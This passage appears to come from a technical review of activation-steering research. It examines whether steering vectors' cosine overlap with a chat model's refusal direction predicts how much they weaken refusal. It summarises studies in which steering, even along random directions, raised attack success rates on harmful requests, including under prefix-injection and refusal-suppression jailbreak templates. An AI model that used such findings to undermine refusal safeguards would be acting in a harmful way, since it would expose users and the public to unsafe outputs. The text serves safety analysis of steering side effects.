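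*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, uses two controls, shuffled labels and random directions that match the activations' covariance. The random directions test whether typical directions in the activation space would have the same effect as the fitted direction, and the shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce that effect even when the labels carry no information.

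### Adapting the test to refusal

SteerCheck measures how closely the null directions align with the steering vector under test. Its standard deviations of 0.014, 0.338 and 0.577 are therefore not thresholds for overlap with refusal. To adapt the method, a researcher would estimate the refusal direction r̂ from separate prompts and hold it fixed, randomise the signs in the trait's prompt pairs, and record each null vector's cosine with r̂. The approximate standard deviation would be

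A_r = RMS(dᵢ·r̂) / RMS(|dᵢ|).

The overlap being measured would itself widen the spread of the null cosines. For example, if every pair had the same difference, and that difference had a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction, every non-zero null vector would have a cosine of exactly 0.3 or −0.3, and the real overlap would not stand out however many pairs were used.

Subtracting d̄ from every difference before randomising the signs avoids this problem. The standard deviation becomes √(r̂ᵀCr̂ / tr C), which is the covariance formula for a fixed direction applied to the pair differences. Suppose d̄ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 to refusal, and the differences have a total variance of 3 around d̄, of which 0.01 is along r̂. The ordinary null has a standard deviation of 0.158, so the overlap is 1.9 standard deviations from zero. Centring reduces the standard deviation to 0.058, so the same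 overlap is 5.2 standard deviations from zero.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative signs has the same effect, because d̄ then cancels. Luo and colleagues balanced the signs in blocks of 16 in a later study. But balancing them excludes the real labelling, in which every sign is positive, from the possible draws. The comparison then depends on a model of the noise and isn't an exact permutation test.

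Another option is to keep the ordinary sign changes but test the inner product d̄·r̂ without scaling d̄ to length one. Its standard deviation does fall as 1/√n. This tests whether the trait's prompt pairs consistently shift the refusal component in one direction. With enough pairs, even a very small shift will be statistically significant.

If two refusal directions share a harmless set as their baseline, the permutation test has to shuffle the harmless prompts too. Shuffling prompts among both harmful categories and the harmless set, with equal group sizes, gives null cosines centred near 1/2. Shuffling only between the two harmful categories would preserve the real difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the null cosines could be much higher.

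None of these procedures removes a template effect present in every prompt pair, because that effect is part of d̄. To measure it, a researcher could build vectors for behaviours unrelated to refusal, using the same template, token position and baseline prompts, and compare each with r̂. At least nineteen such behaviours would be needed to reach a p-value of 5%. Choosing them is hard because a behaviour that seems unrelated to refusal may still share something with it inside the model.

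## Testing published overlaps with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues measured the cosines between steering vectors for nine behaviours and the refusal direction in six chat models, as well as how steering changed the attack success rate. Their preprint gives no random or permuted baseline for the cosines, so readers have to compare them with chance themselves.

### How Li and colleagues measured overlap

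Li and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. They used contrastive activation addition to build a vector for each of nine behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, openness, corrigibility, self-awareness, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, opposition to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For the refusal direction, they followed the method of Arditi and colleagues, again with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and accepted only candidates from the first 80% of the layers.

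They then steered each model on 100 harmful requests, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They tested each request alone and inside each of two standard jailbreak templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

Steering towards sycophancy or self-awareness generally raised the attack success rate, and both vectors had negative cosines with the refusal direction. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs lowered it, and those vectors had positive cosines. Reversing the sign of the multiplier roughly reversed the effects. These effects would have been hard to guess from what the behaviours mean, since coordinating with other AIs doesn't seem likely to make a model more cautious.

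Averaged over behaviours and multipliers, steering changed the attack success rate by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points when the models saw the request alone, and by as much as 20.6 points in Qwen 14B under prefix injection. The rise from 4% to 42% in Qwen 14B under self-awareness steering is therefore an extreme case. The average change in that model without a jailbreak template was 3.3 points.

### How large the cosines are

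Li and colleagues show the individual cosines in a heatmap, and their regression tables allow a rough estimate of the typical size. For each steering vector, they calculated a safety slope, which is the change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of multiplier:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3.

Within each model, they then fitted a straight line to the nine vectors:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂).

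In any fit of this kind, γ₁ equals the correlation ρ times the standard deviation (SD) of the slopes, divided by the standard deviation of the cosines. Rearranging gives

SD of cosines = |ρ| × SD of slopes / |γ₁|.

The average absolute change in attack success rate reasonably approximates the spread of the slopes, because the non-zero multipliers have an average size of 1 and the slopes are positive for some behaviours and negative for others. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the estimate is 0.95 × 20.64/180.71, or about 0.11. The table gives a range for each model because the three test conditions produce slightly different estimates. It leaves out prefix injection for Qwen 3B, where the line didn't fit.

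| Model | Width | Estimated typical cosine, ignoring sign | In isotropic standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2,048 | 0.10–0.13 | 4.5–6.0 |
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 0.07–0.09 | 4.6–5.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.06–0.09 | 3.5–4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 3,584 | 0.10–0.12 | 5.9–7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 0.10–0.13 | 7.2–9.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 5,120 | 0.06–0.07 | 4.4–5.1 |

These estimates assume that the cosines are centred near zero, which seems reasonable given their mixed signs. The estimates are probably a little high, because a change that is the same for positive and negative multipliers adds to the average change but cancels out of the slope. Individual behaviours can lie well above or below the typical value.

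### Testing the cosines against three null models

The test against the isotropic null comes first because it needs only the model's width. Nine behaviours in six models make 54 comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold is 3.31 standard deviations. That is a cosine of 0.046 at width 5,120 and 0.073 at width 2,048. The typical overlap exceeds the threshold in Llama 7B, Qwen 3B and all the larger models, and by a smaller margin in Gemma 7B. Some of the 54 cosines may still fall below it, but as a group these vectors don't look like random directions. The overlaps are still small, since a cosine of 0.10 puts only 1% of a vector's squared length along the refusal direction.

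Noise in the refusal direction should hardly affect this result. Joad and colleagues worked with a different model, but their data imply a reliability of about 0.92 with 32 prompts per group. The signal-to-noise formula gives 0.98 for the 128 prompts per group that Li and colleagues used. Noise in the trait vectors could matter more, and would make the measured overlaps smaller than the true ones.

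The next step for the covariance-based null is to estimate the covariance of the activations at the steering layer and the answer-letter position. The standard deviation of the chance overlap is then the square root of the fraction of the activation variance that lies along r̂.

A cosine of 0.10 is significant at the 5% level only if the refusal direction holds less than (0.10/1.96)², or 0.26%, of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly across 5,120 dimensions, each direction would hold 0.02%. The overlap is therefore no longer significant if the refusal direction holds about 13 times the average share, which wouldn't be surprising for a direction that separates two very different kinds of prompt.

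If only the participation ratio is known, a researcher can treat the refusal direction as another draw with the same covariance and use 1/√PR as the standard deviation of the chance cosine. Different nulls can then be compared on one scale by converting each standard deviation into an effective number of dimensions, 1/SD². *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this in a model's parameter space, where the cosines of a random vector had a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶. This gave an effective dimension of about 10¹⁰, which matched the number of trained parameters. For activations, the effective dimension can be far below the width.

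The trait vectors and the refusal direction come from different prompts and different token positions, so they have no average in common. The construction-matched null is therefore not the cosine of 1/2 expected for directions with a shared baseline.

The nine trait vectors could still share a component, such as an answer-letter effect. A shared component would shift all nine cosines in the same direction, so it can't fully explain a mixture of signs. But the letters could produce both signs if the desired answer was mostly (A) in some datasets and mostly (B) in others. Answers that amount to yes or no could do the same if the desired answer was mostly yes in some datasets and mostly no in others.

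A researcher could test for this with the centred sign-randomised null, whose standard deviation depends on what fraction of the pair differences' variance lies along r̂.

The next table applies all three nulls to a cosine of 0.15 at width 5,120. Only the isotropic row depends on a known quantity. The participation ratios and variance shares in the other rows are illustrative, not measured from any model that Li and colleagues tested.

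| Null model | Assumption | Chance standard deviation | Size of a 0.15 cosine, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Width 5,120 | 0.014 | 10.7 |
| Covariance-based | Participation ratio 250 | 0.063 | 2.4 |
| Covariance-based | Participation ratio 25 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Construction-matched | 0.1% of variance along r̂ | 0.032 | 4.7 |
| Construction-matched | 1% of variance along r̂ | 0.10 | 1.5 |

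*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes reporting similarity on a scale where scores up to the null's critical value become 0 and perfect similarity is 1. If the scale were linear above the critical value, a cosine of 0.15 would score about 0.13 under the isotropic null and 0 under a null with a participation ratio of 25.

The construction-matched test is worth running even when an effect passes the covariance-based one. *What Would Falsify It?* found that a direction for a misleading hint about the answer had a larger effect than a random direction matched to the activations' geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. The paper tested causal effects rather than cosines, but the same thing could happen with an overlap.

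There is also a choice about which direction to randomise. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares directions for emotional meaning in the word embeddings of two languages. It shuffles the labels in both datasets, refits both directions and recomputes the cosine. If the two refitted directions are independent draws with covariances C₁ and C₂, the variance of their cosine is approximately

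tr(C₁C₂) / (tr C₁ · tr C₂).

For refusal, keeping r̂ fixed is better because separate experiments have shown that it controls refusals. Shuffling its labels would replace it with a direction that probably doesn't control them.

The choice of permutation test can affect the conclusion. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale, and uses four permutation tests with 20,000 draws each. Evidence for the ordering was strong in the test that kept the observed axis fixed, but weaker in tests that rebuilt the axis after each shuffle.

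Comparing the nine behaviours with one another gives a further, crude check. Their cosines with refusal have an estimated spread of 0.06 to 0.13, depending on the model, so an overlap of 0.10 is ordinary among vectors that Li and colleagues built in the same way. This spread is roughly what chance produces under their procedure if most of the behaviours have nothing to do with refusal, but it partly reflects real relationships if most are related to refusal. Nine behaviours are too few to tell, and Li and colleagues did not choose them to be unrelated to refusal.

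The overlaps therefore pass the isotropic test, but the published data don't show whether they pass the other two. Guda's participation ratios for chat models were mostly below 25, and at those values the covariance-based null would easily account for overlaps of 0.10. However, those ratios are probably too low, and the null would be much stricter if the refusal direction mostly avoids the high-variance dimensions.

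### A persona overlap with a random baseline

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses a random direction as a baseline for the overlap it reports. Its vector for a compliant persona had a cosine of −0.180 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B. All the cosines with the random direction were below 0.045 in absolute value.

A single random direction is a weak baseline because it gives only one draw per comparison. The largest of the six random cosines, −0.042 in Llama, is 2.7 standard deviations from zero, which should happen about once in 140 draws. The isotropic formula is more precise and puts the persona overlaps at 11.5 and 16.7 standard deviations from zero.

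The covariance-based null is again much more lenient. With Guda's participation ratio of 9.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the cosine of −0.180 is about half a standard deviation from zero. Some overlap would also be unsurprising because a compliant persona is close to the opposite of one that refuses. One of the questions used to elicit the persona included the request "No warnings or caveats".

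The paper calls the two directions approximately orthogonal and concludes that direct cancellation can't explain why persona steering weakens refusal, but the cosine alone doesn't justify that conclusion. With the paper's multiplier of 3, steering Llama moves the refusal component by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 times the length of the rescaled persona vector. Whether this shift is enough to cancel refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along r̂.

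The interventions are better evidence. Persona steering at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised it only to 2.6%, while removing the persona component at layer 22 raised it to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6%. The paper emphasises a higher figure, 96.8%, from removing the persona component at layer 20, but that mostly undoes the steering applied at the same layer.

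### What the regressions add

An overlap that is typical under a null model can still affect refusals. The regressions provide separate evidence on this because they test whether vectors with different cosines have different effects. The table gives R², the share of the variation in safety slopes that the cosine accounts for.

| Model | Request alone | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
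| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Seventeen of the 18 relationships are negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception is Qwen 3B under prefix injection, possibly because steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little effect to explain. Qwen 3B follows the general pattern in the other two conditions.

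False refusals of harmless requests fit the pattern too. In the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness, which points away from refusal, made them less common. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, made them much more common. The overlap therefore seems related to refusal in general, not just to the jailbreak templates.

These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from only nine points. For a correlation of −0.93, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to −0.70, so the true R² could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.97. The six models also aren't independent replications, because their results all use the same nine behaviours and four of the models belong to one family. Several of the behaviours concern an AI system's attitude to itself or its goals.

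The nine vectors also fall into two clusters, one with negative cosines and higher attack success rates, the other with positive cosines and lower rates. Two clusters can produce a high R² even when there is no relationship within either one. For example, if the clusters are centred at −1 and +1 on both axes, in suitable units, and points scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation (ignoring its sign) is about 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92, which gives an R² of 0.84. A regression like this shows that the two groups of behaviours differ, but it is much weaker evidence that a cosine of −0.15 is worse than one of −0.10.

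The safety slope also leaves out any effect that has the same sign in both directions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for three behaviours. Under one automated attack, the average attack success rate rose by 29.9 points at a multiplier of +1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. The slope would be only 2.1 points per unit, even though steering made the model much less safe in both directions. An effect that depended only on the push along the refusal direction would have changed sign with the multiplier.

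Li and colleagues interpret the steeper regression lines in larger models as greater sensitivity to overlap. Under prefix injection, γ₁ goes from −125 in Qwen 7B to −193 in Qwen 32B. But the push along r̂ depends on the length of the steering vector, which the cosine ignores. Li and Kasneci used smaller multipliers when training their method on Qwen 14B because its activations were larger at the steering layer, so part of the trend could come from longer vectors. With the request alone, γ₁ shows little sign of a trend, at −22, −27, −20 and −29 from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. Regressing on the unscaled inner product v · r̂ would help separate sensitivity from length.

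### Why removing the overlap changes so little

If the overlap causes the change in safety, removing it should remove most of the change. Li and colleagues tested this by using directional ablation to remove the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it to the model. The new vector has a cosine of zero with the refusal direction, but it still changed the attack success rate almost as much as the original. Averaged over the three test conditions, the mean absolute change fell by 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other five models. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

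From the regressions, we would expect a much larger drop. If the cosine accounts for a share R² of the variance and γ₀ is near zero, setting every cosine to zero should leave about √(1 − R²) of the typical effect. For the five larger models under prefix injection, the expected reduction is 61% to 70%, but the measured reduction was 16% to 24%.

Measurement noise explains some of the gap where the effects were small. Each condition had 100 harmful requests, so one changed answer moves the rate by about a point, and increases and decreases caused by noise don't cancel when absolute changes are averaged. In Llama 7B with the request alone, the average change was only 1.5 points to begin with. Noise this small can't explain the 17 points that remained in Qwen 14B.

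Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector orthogonal to r̂ can still overlap with the others. For example, suppose refusal depended equally on five orthogonal directions and every steering vector overlapped equally with all five. The cosine with any one of them would then predict the safety effect perfectly, but removing that component would reduce the effect by only 20%. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows that a high R² is compatible with a weak ablation effect.

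The other explanation is that later layers reintroduce the refusal component. The subtraction makes the steering vector orthogonal to r̂ at the layer where it enters the model, but later layers are nonlinear and can turn other parts of the vector into movement along refusal directions. A researcher could test this by holding the refusal component at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the attack success rate then stayed near its baseline, that would support this explanation. If the rate still changed, other directions would have to be involved.

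Another possibility is that the cosine mainly identifies which cluster a behaviour belongs to. Behaviours in one cluster might weaken refusal for some other shared reason, such as making the model more agreeable in general, and their overlap with r̂ would then be more a side effect than a cause of the weaker refusal.

Even so, a reduction of about 20% is large for such a small edit. With a cosine of 0.10, the subtraction removes 1% of the vector's squared length and shortens it by only 0.5%. If the effect on safety depended only on the vector's length, it would hardly have changed. This suggests that the refusal component affects safety far more than its size would indicate.

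The study lacks a control that could confirm this. Removing an isotropic random direction wouldn't be a fair comparison, because at width 5,120 it would typically take out only about 0.02% of the squared length. A better control is a direction u that has the same cosine c with the steering vector as r̂ does but is otherwise random:

u = c v̂ + √(1 − c²) w,

where w is a random unit vector orthogonal to v̂. Removing u shortens the vector by exactly as much as removing r̂. If it left the safety effect largely intact, the 15% to 25% reduction would be specific to refusal.

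Li and Kasneci repeated the ablation in three models, with three behaviours and seven test conditions. They report average attack success rates without steering, with steering, and with steering after removing the refusal component.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering without the refusal component | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 13% |
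| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 15% |

The ablation worked considerably better in Qwen 14B than in the other two models. In the worst combination of behaviour and attack for Llama, the rate was 51.2% before ablation and 51.4% after. Li and Kasneci conclude that the standard refusal direction isn't necessarily the one most responsible for a given vector's effect on safety. They reduced the rate much more by learning which direction to remove.

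## Safety effects of vectors that barely overlap with refusal

Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their steering vectors, so that the vectors had a cosine of zero with the refusal direction, but most of the effect on safety remained. The vectors still represented behaviours such as self-awareness, which might weaken refusal in another way. Random directions are a cleaner test of whether chance-level overlap is harmless, because they don't represent anything in particular.

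### Steering in random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, ran this test on Llama, Qwen and Falcon chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They drew each direction from the isotropic distribution and added it to the residual stream at one layer, for both prompt and answer tokens. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which Li and colleagues also used, and another language model judged the answers. Their compliance rate is the same as the attack success rate.

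In the February 2026 version of the paper, random steering raised this rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and setting. The first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%.

The steering strength is a multiple k of the average length of the activations at that layer. Multiples in the first version of the paper ranged from 0.75 to 2, and the later version describes the strengths in its main tests as moderate. These are still large interventions by the standards of steering. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to the activation, so by Pythagoras, adding the vector makes the activation about √(1 + k²) times as long. The random vector accounts for about half of the squared length of the result at k = 1 and about 80% at k = 2.

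Compliance didn't rise steadily with steering strength. Very strong vectors made the text incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. In a check against human labels, 6 of 100 answers the judge marked as harmful were safe, so false alarms explain only a small part of the effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. Compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than with random directions, and some of the most harmful features represented innocuous concepts such as brand identity. Some harmful compliance occurred with 817 of the features, but a low success rate per request could produce a count that high. If every feature had a 1.7% chance of success on each request, independently of the others, about 82% of the features would succeed at least once in 100 requests.

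A feature that worked on one request often failed on others. The most effective feature succeeded on 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one category of request did little to predict success on another. This is evidence against explaining the effect by a single refusal component. If a vector only pushed activations along r̂, requests would differ only in how big a push they needed, and any vector that succeeded on a hard request would also succeed on all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a weak tendency toward this pattern.

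### The refusal cosines of the most harmful features

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction. For the model's width of 4,096, the isotropic null predicts an average absolute cosine of 0.0125. The seven cosines that the paper lists average 0.013 in absolute size, almost exactly the chance value. But the paper reports a mean of 0.027, about twice the chance value, with a spread of 0.0208.

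The stated mean of 0.027 is higher than chance would predict, whether it averages absolute or signed values. For absolute values, 30 random directions would give a mean of 0.0125 with a standard error of 0.0017, so the stated mean is more than eight standard errors too high. For signed values, the expected mean is zero with a standard error of 0.0029, so it is more than nine standard errors too high. A positive signed mean would also be odd, because these features would then point slightly towards refusal even though they weaken it.

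The first reading seems more likely because the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 1.30, close to the 1.32 expected for the absolute values of a normal variable centred on zero. The underlying cosines would then have a standard deviation of about 0.034. But the seven listed values would be unusually small, because the other 23 would have to average about 0.031.

The cosines are therefore near zero, but they may be larger than chance would produce. Although a cosine of 0.027 puts only 0.07% of a vector's squared length along the refusal direction, an average of that size over 30 features is clearly too large for isotropic directions. The excess may have nothing to do with refusal, because a covariance-based null with an effective dimension of about 900 would also produce it, and there is no reason to expect sparse-autoencoder features to be isotropic.

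### Matching vectors by how much they disturb the output

Korznikov and colleagues compared vectors of equal length. In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues instead matched vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

where p is the unsteered distribution over the next token, q is the steered one, and the sum runs over all tokens y. They adjusted each vector's multiplier until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, and never used the behaviour they were testing to choose it. For scale, a divergence of 0.1 separates an even choice between two tokens from a choice of 71 to 29.

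For small interventions, a short calculation connects this disturbance to the change in behaviour. Let s be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers to refuse, and let ∇s be its gradient, the direction in activation space along which it rises fastest. Adding m v changes the score by about

Δs ≈ m (v · ∇s).

The divergence has no first-order term, because it is zero without steering and can't be negative. It therefore grows with the square of the multiplier,

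KL ≈ ½ m² vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. *FishBack* (2026) obtains it by starting from the Fisher information of the output distribution and carrying it back through the later layers to the point of steering. If the permitted divergence is κ, the multiplier must be m = √(2κ / vᵀFv), the rule that *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses to set its steering strength. Substituting it into the first formula gives

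Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with ∇s = (3, 1), and F is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.25. At equal length, a vector along the first axis changes the score three times as much as one along the second. But the output is also much more sensitive to changes along the first axis, so with κ = 0.1, the first vector can have a length of at most 0.15, while the second can have a length of up to 0.89. At these maximum lengths, the second vector changes the score more, by 0.89 compared with 0.45.

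Because the refusal direction r̂ doesn't appear in the formula, a vector's cosine with r̂ predicts a change in refusal only to the extent that r̂ resembles ∇s. The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions at matched disturbance. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector had only 13% to 27% of the effect of the difference-in-means direction in a Llama and a Qwen model, and 61% to 72% in a Gemma model. For sentiment, it had 76% to 105% of the effect, so the gap depends on the concept.

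Matching vectors by how much they disturb answers to neutral prompts doesn't show how much they disturb answers to harmful ones. The quadratic approximation is also reliable only for small steps. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that for big steps, the true divergence can be larger or smaller than the approximation.

### How the effect changes with the cosine

Luo and colleagues measured how all 960 null directions affected anti-sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, at matched disturbance. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the answer that doesn't simply agree with the user. The real steering vector raised it by 4.23. Isotropic directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and one in twenty raised it by more than 2.35. The table combines the isotropic directions with the two less random families.

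| Cosine with the real vector | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 has 9% of its squared length along the real vector, yet it had almost three quarters of the real vector's effect. The negative half of the table suggests that alignment still matters beyond that point. Under the first-order formula, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so isotropic directions should average zero. Their average was 1.12, which has to come from something that doesn't depend on the vector's sign.

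Comparing the effects at opposite cosines separates the two contributions. Half the difference between the effects at +0.49 and −0.49 is the part that reverses with the vector, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. The last row uses the real vector and its exact negative, which changed the score by −3.90.

| Size of the cosine | Part that reverses with the sign | Part that keeps its sign |
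|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The reversing part is roughly proportional to the cosine, at 4.1 to 5.0 times its size, as the first-order formula predicts if F doesn't vary much between directions. At a cosine of 0.30, it would account for about 1.3 of the 3.07, so more than half of the effect would come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. This may be because the model starts out inclined to agree with the user, and almost any disturbance weakens that inclination.

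In a second experiment with a similar result, Luo and colleagues built directions with a chosen cosine to the measured gradient ∇s. Increasing this cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. But a straight line through the two smallest cosines, 0.02 and 0.03, gives an effect of about 1.1 at a cosine of zero, close to the isotropic average. The real steering vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient, so even a very effective vector can be almost orthogonal to the direction of fastest change.

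These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did the analysis after seeing the effects. The rows also mix families that differ in more than their cosines. The results don't measure refusal, so the 26.5% isn't an estimate of how much a random vector weakens it. However, they show that an effect can be substantial at zero overlap and still depend strongly on direction.

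### Why nearly orthogonal vectors can weaken refusal

The simpler of steering strength's two effects is that a longer vector moves the activation further along the refusal direction r̂. At width 4,096, a random vector twice as long as the activation typically shifts the refusal component by 2/64, or about 3%, of the activation's length. If harmful and harmless prompts were separated along r̂ by a quarter of the activation's length, this shift would cover an eighth of the gap.

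Random pushes go towards refusal as often as away from it, but they don't cancel out in a compliance rate that starts at 0%, because it can't fall any further. Suppose the pushes on a refusal score follow a normal distribution, and the model complies once the score falls below a threshold. A compliance rate of 1% then means that a typical request scores 2.3 standard deviations above the threshold, and a rate of 13% means that it scores 1.1 above.

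Strength also brings in the second-order term that the linear formula leaves out:

Δs ≈ m (v · ∇s) + ½ m² vᵀQv,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Averaged over random unit vectors, the first term is zero and the second is ½ m² tr(Q)/d. Doubling the multiplier doubles the first term for any given vector but quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues found signs of this in a separate series of tests, where the divergence grew with the square of the multiplier as predicted, but the behavioural effect was not proportional to the multiplier.

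The trace in this average adds up the curvature along every direction. A random vector has a component of about 1/64 of its length along each of the 4,096 axes. If refusal depends on many features being in their usual range, movement along most axes would lower the score a little, and these losses would add up. A random vector exactly orthogonal to r̂ would then cause nearly the same loss as any other.

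Guda provides some evidence that small changes add up in this way for next-token predictions. At an early layer, halving the activation's components along thousands of background directions changed the output about as much as fully randomising the four directions that best separated the prompts (a divergence of about 0.047 in both cases). The experiment did not measure refusals.

Later layers then transform whatever steering adds. Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block. If steering adds a random vector twice as long as the activation, this rescaling divides everything that was already there, including the refusal component, by about √5, or 2.2. The next block then receives a refusal signal less than half as strong, even if the vector has no component along r̂. Other signals weaken just as much, so it isn't clear that this alone would reduce refusals,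 and the published experiments don't isolate the effect.

Models also resist small disturbances to their activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studied how models respond when an activation rotates towards another direction without changing length. The response stays low for small rotations, a pattern called an activation plateau, and how well the model resists depends on the direction. A random vector could therefore be nearly harmless at one strength and harmful at a higher one.

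This may help to reconcile Korznikov and colleagues' results with a control in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), where random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. The paper used strengths that kept the text fluent for its real steering vectors, and 7.5 times the usual strength for the random ones. The control was small, with one sampling seed, and it measured average scores, which could hide a few serious failures, instead of counting answers to harmful requests.

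The cosine at the steered layer may also not reflect what happens in later layers. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for the same two attributes could be almost orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering had much less effect in late layers than in early or middle ones, which is consistent with some of the damage developing as the disturbance passes through the network.

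Training can link two behaviours in a way that persists after the overlap between their directions is removed. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. Steering towards the first trait could bring out the second, even after the researchers removed the second trait's direction from the steering vector. The link was artificial, but it shows that a vector can be orthogonal to a behaviour's direction at the steering layer and still affect that behaviour.

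### When the refusal cosine does predict safety

Vectors that barely overlap with refusal can still weaken it, yet the cosine predicted safety effects well for the contrastive vectors of Li and colleagues, partly because their cosines covered a wider range than those of random directions. Suppose the cosines of the contrastive vectors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and account for 90% of the variance in safety effects. Among random directions at width 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.0156, so the variance due to the cosine is about 41 times smaller. If everything else varies as much as before, the cosine now accounts for only 18% of the total variance.

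Luo and colleagues saw the same contrast in a single experiment. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 among the sign-randomised directions, whose cosines varied widely, and 0.16 among isotropic directions.

The two refusal studies also measure different parts of the effect. Li and colleagues' safety slope keeps only the part that reverses when the vector's sign is flipped. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over random directions, where v and −v are equally likely, so the reversing part cancels and their result mainly measures the damage that steering does in either direction. Both findings can be right, because a vector can weaken refusal through its overlap with r̂ and through general disturbance at the same time.

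Ong and colleagues provide more direct evidence against relying on the cosine with refusal. They measured how steering towards one behaviour changed 66 others in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. For 26 of the smaller Gemma model's steering vectors, they compared the cosine with refusal to the measured change in refusal in three ways, and found correlations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24. With only 26 vectors, the 95% confidence intervals extend up to about 0.4 for the first two correlations and 0.6 for the third. A moderate relationship is still possible, but not one as strong as Li and colleagues found, at least for this model and these prompts.

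Only one of the six prompt sets that Ong and colleagues used contained borderline-harmful requests, and none contained jailbreaks, so refusals had little opportunity to change on the other five. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts its safety effects in general, but it doesn't refute the relationship on harmful requests.

Across all pairs of behaviours, similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The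 first-order formula allows this because one effect depends on vᵢ · ∇sⱼ and the other on vⱼ · ∇sᵢ, which need not match in size or sign.

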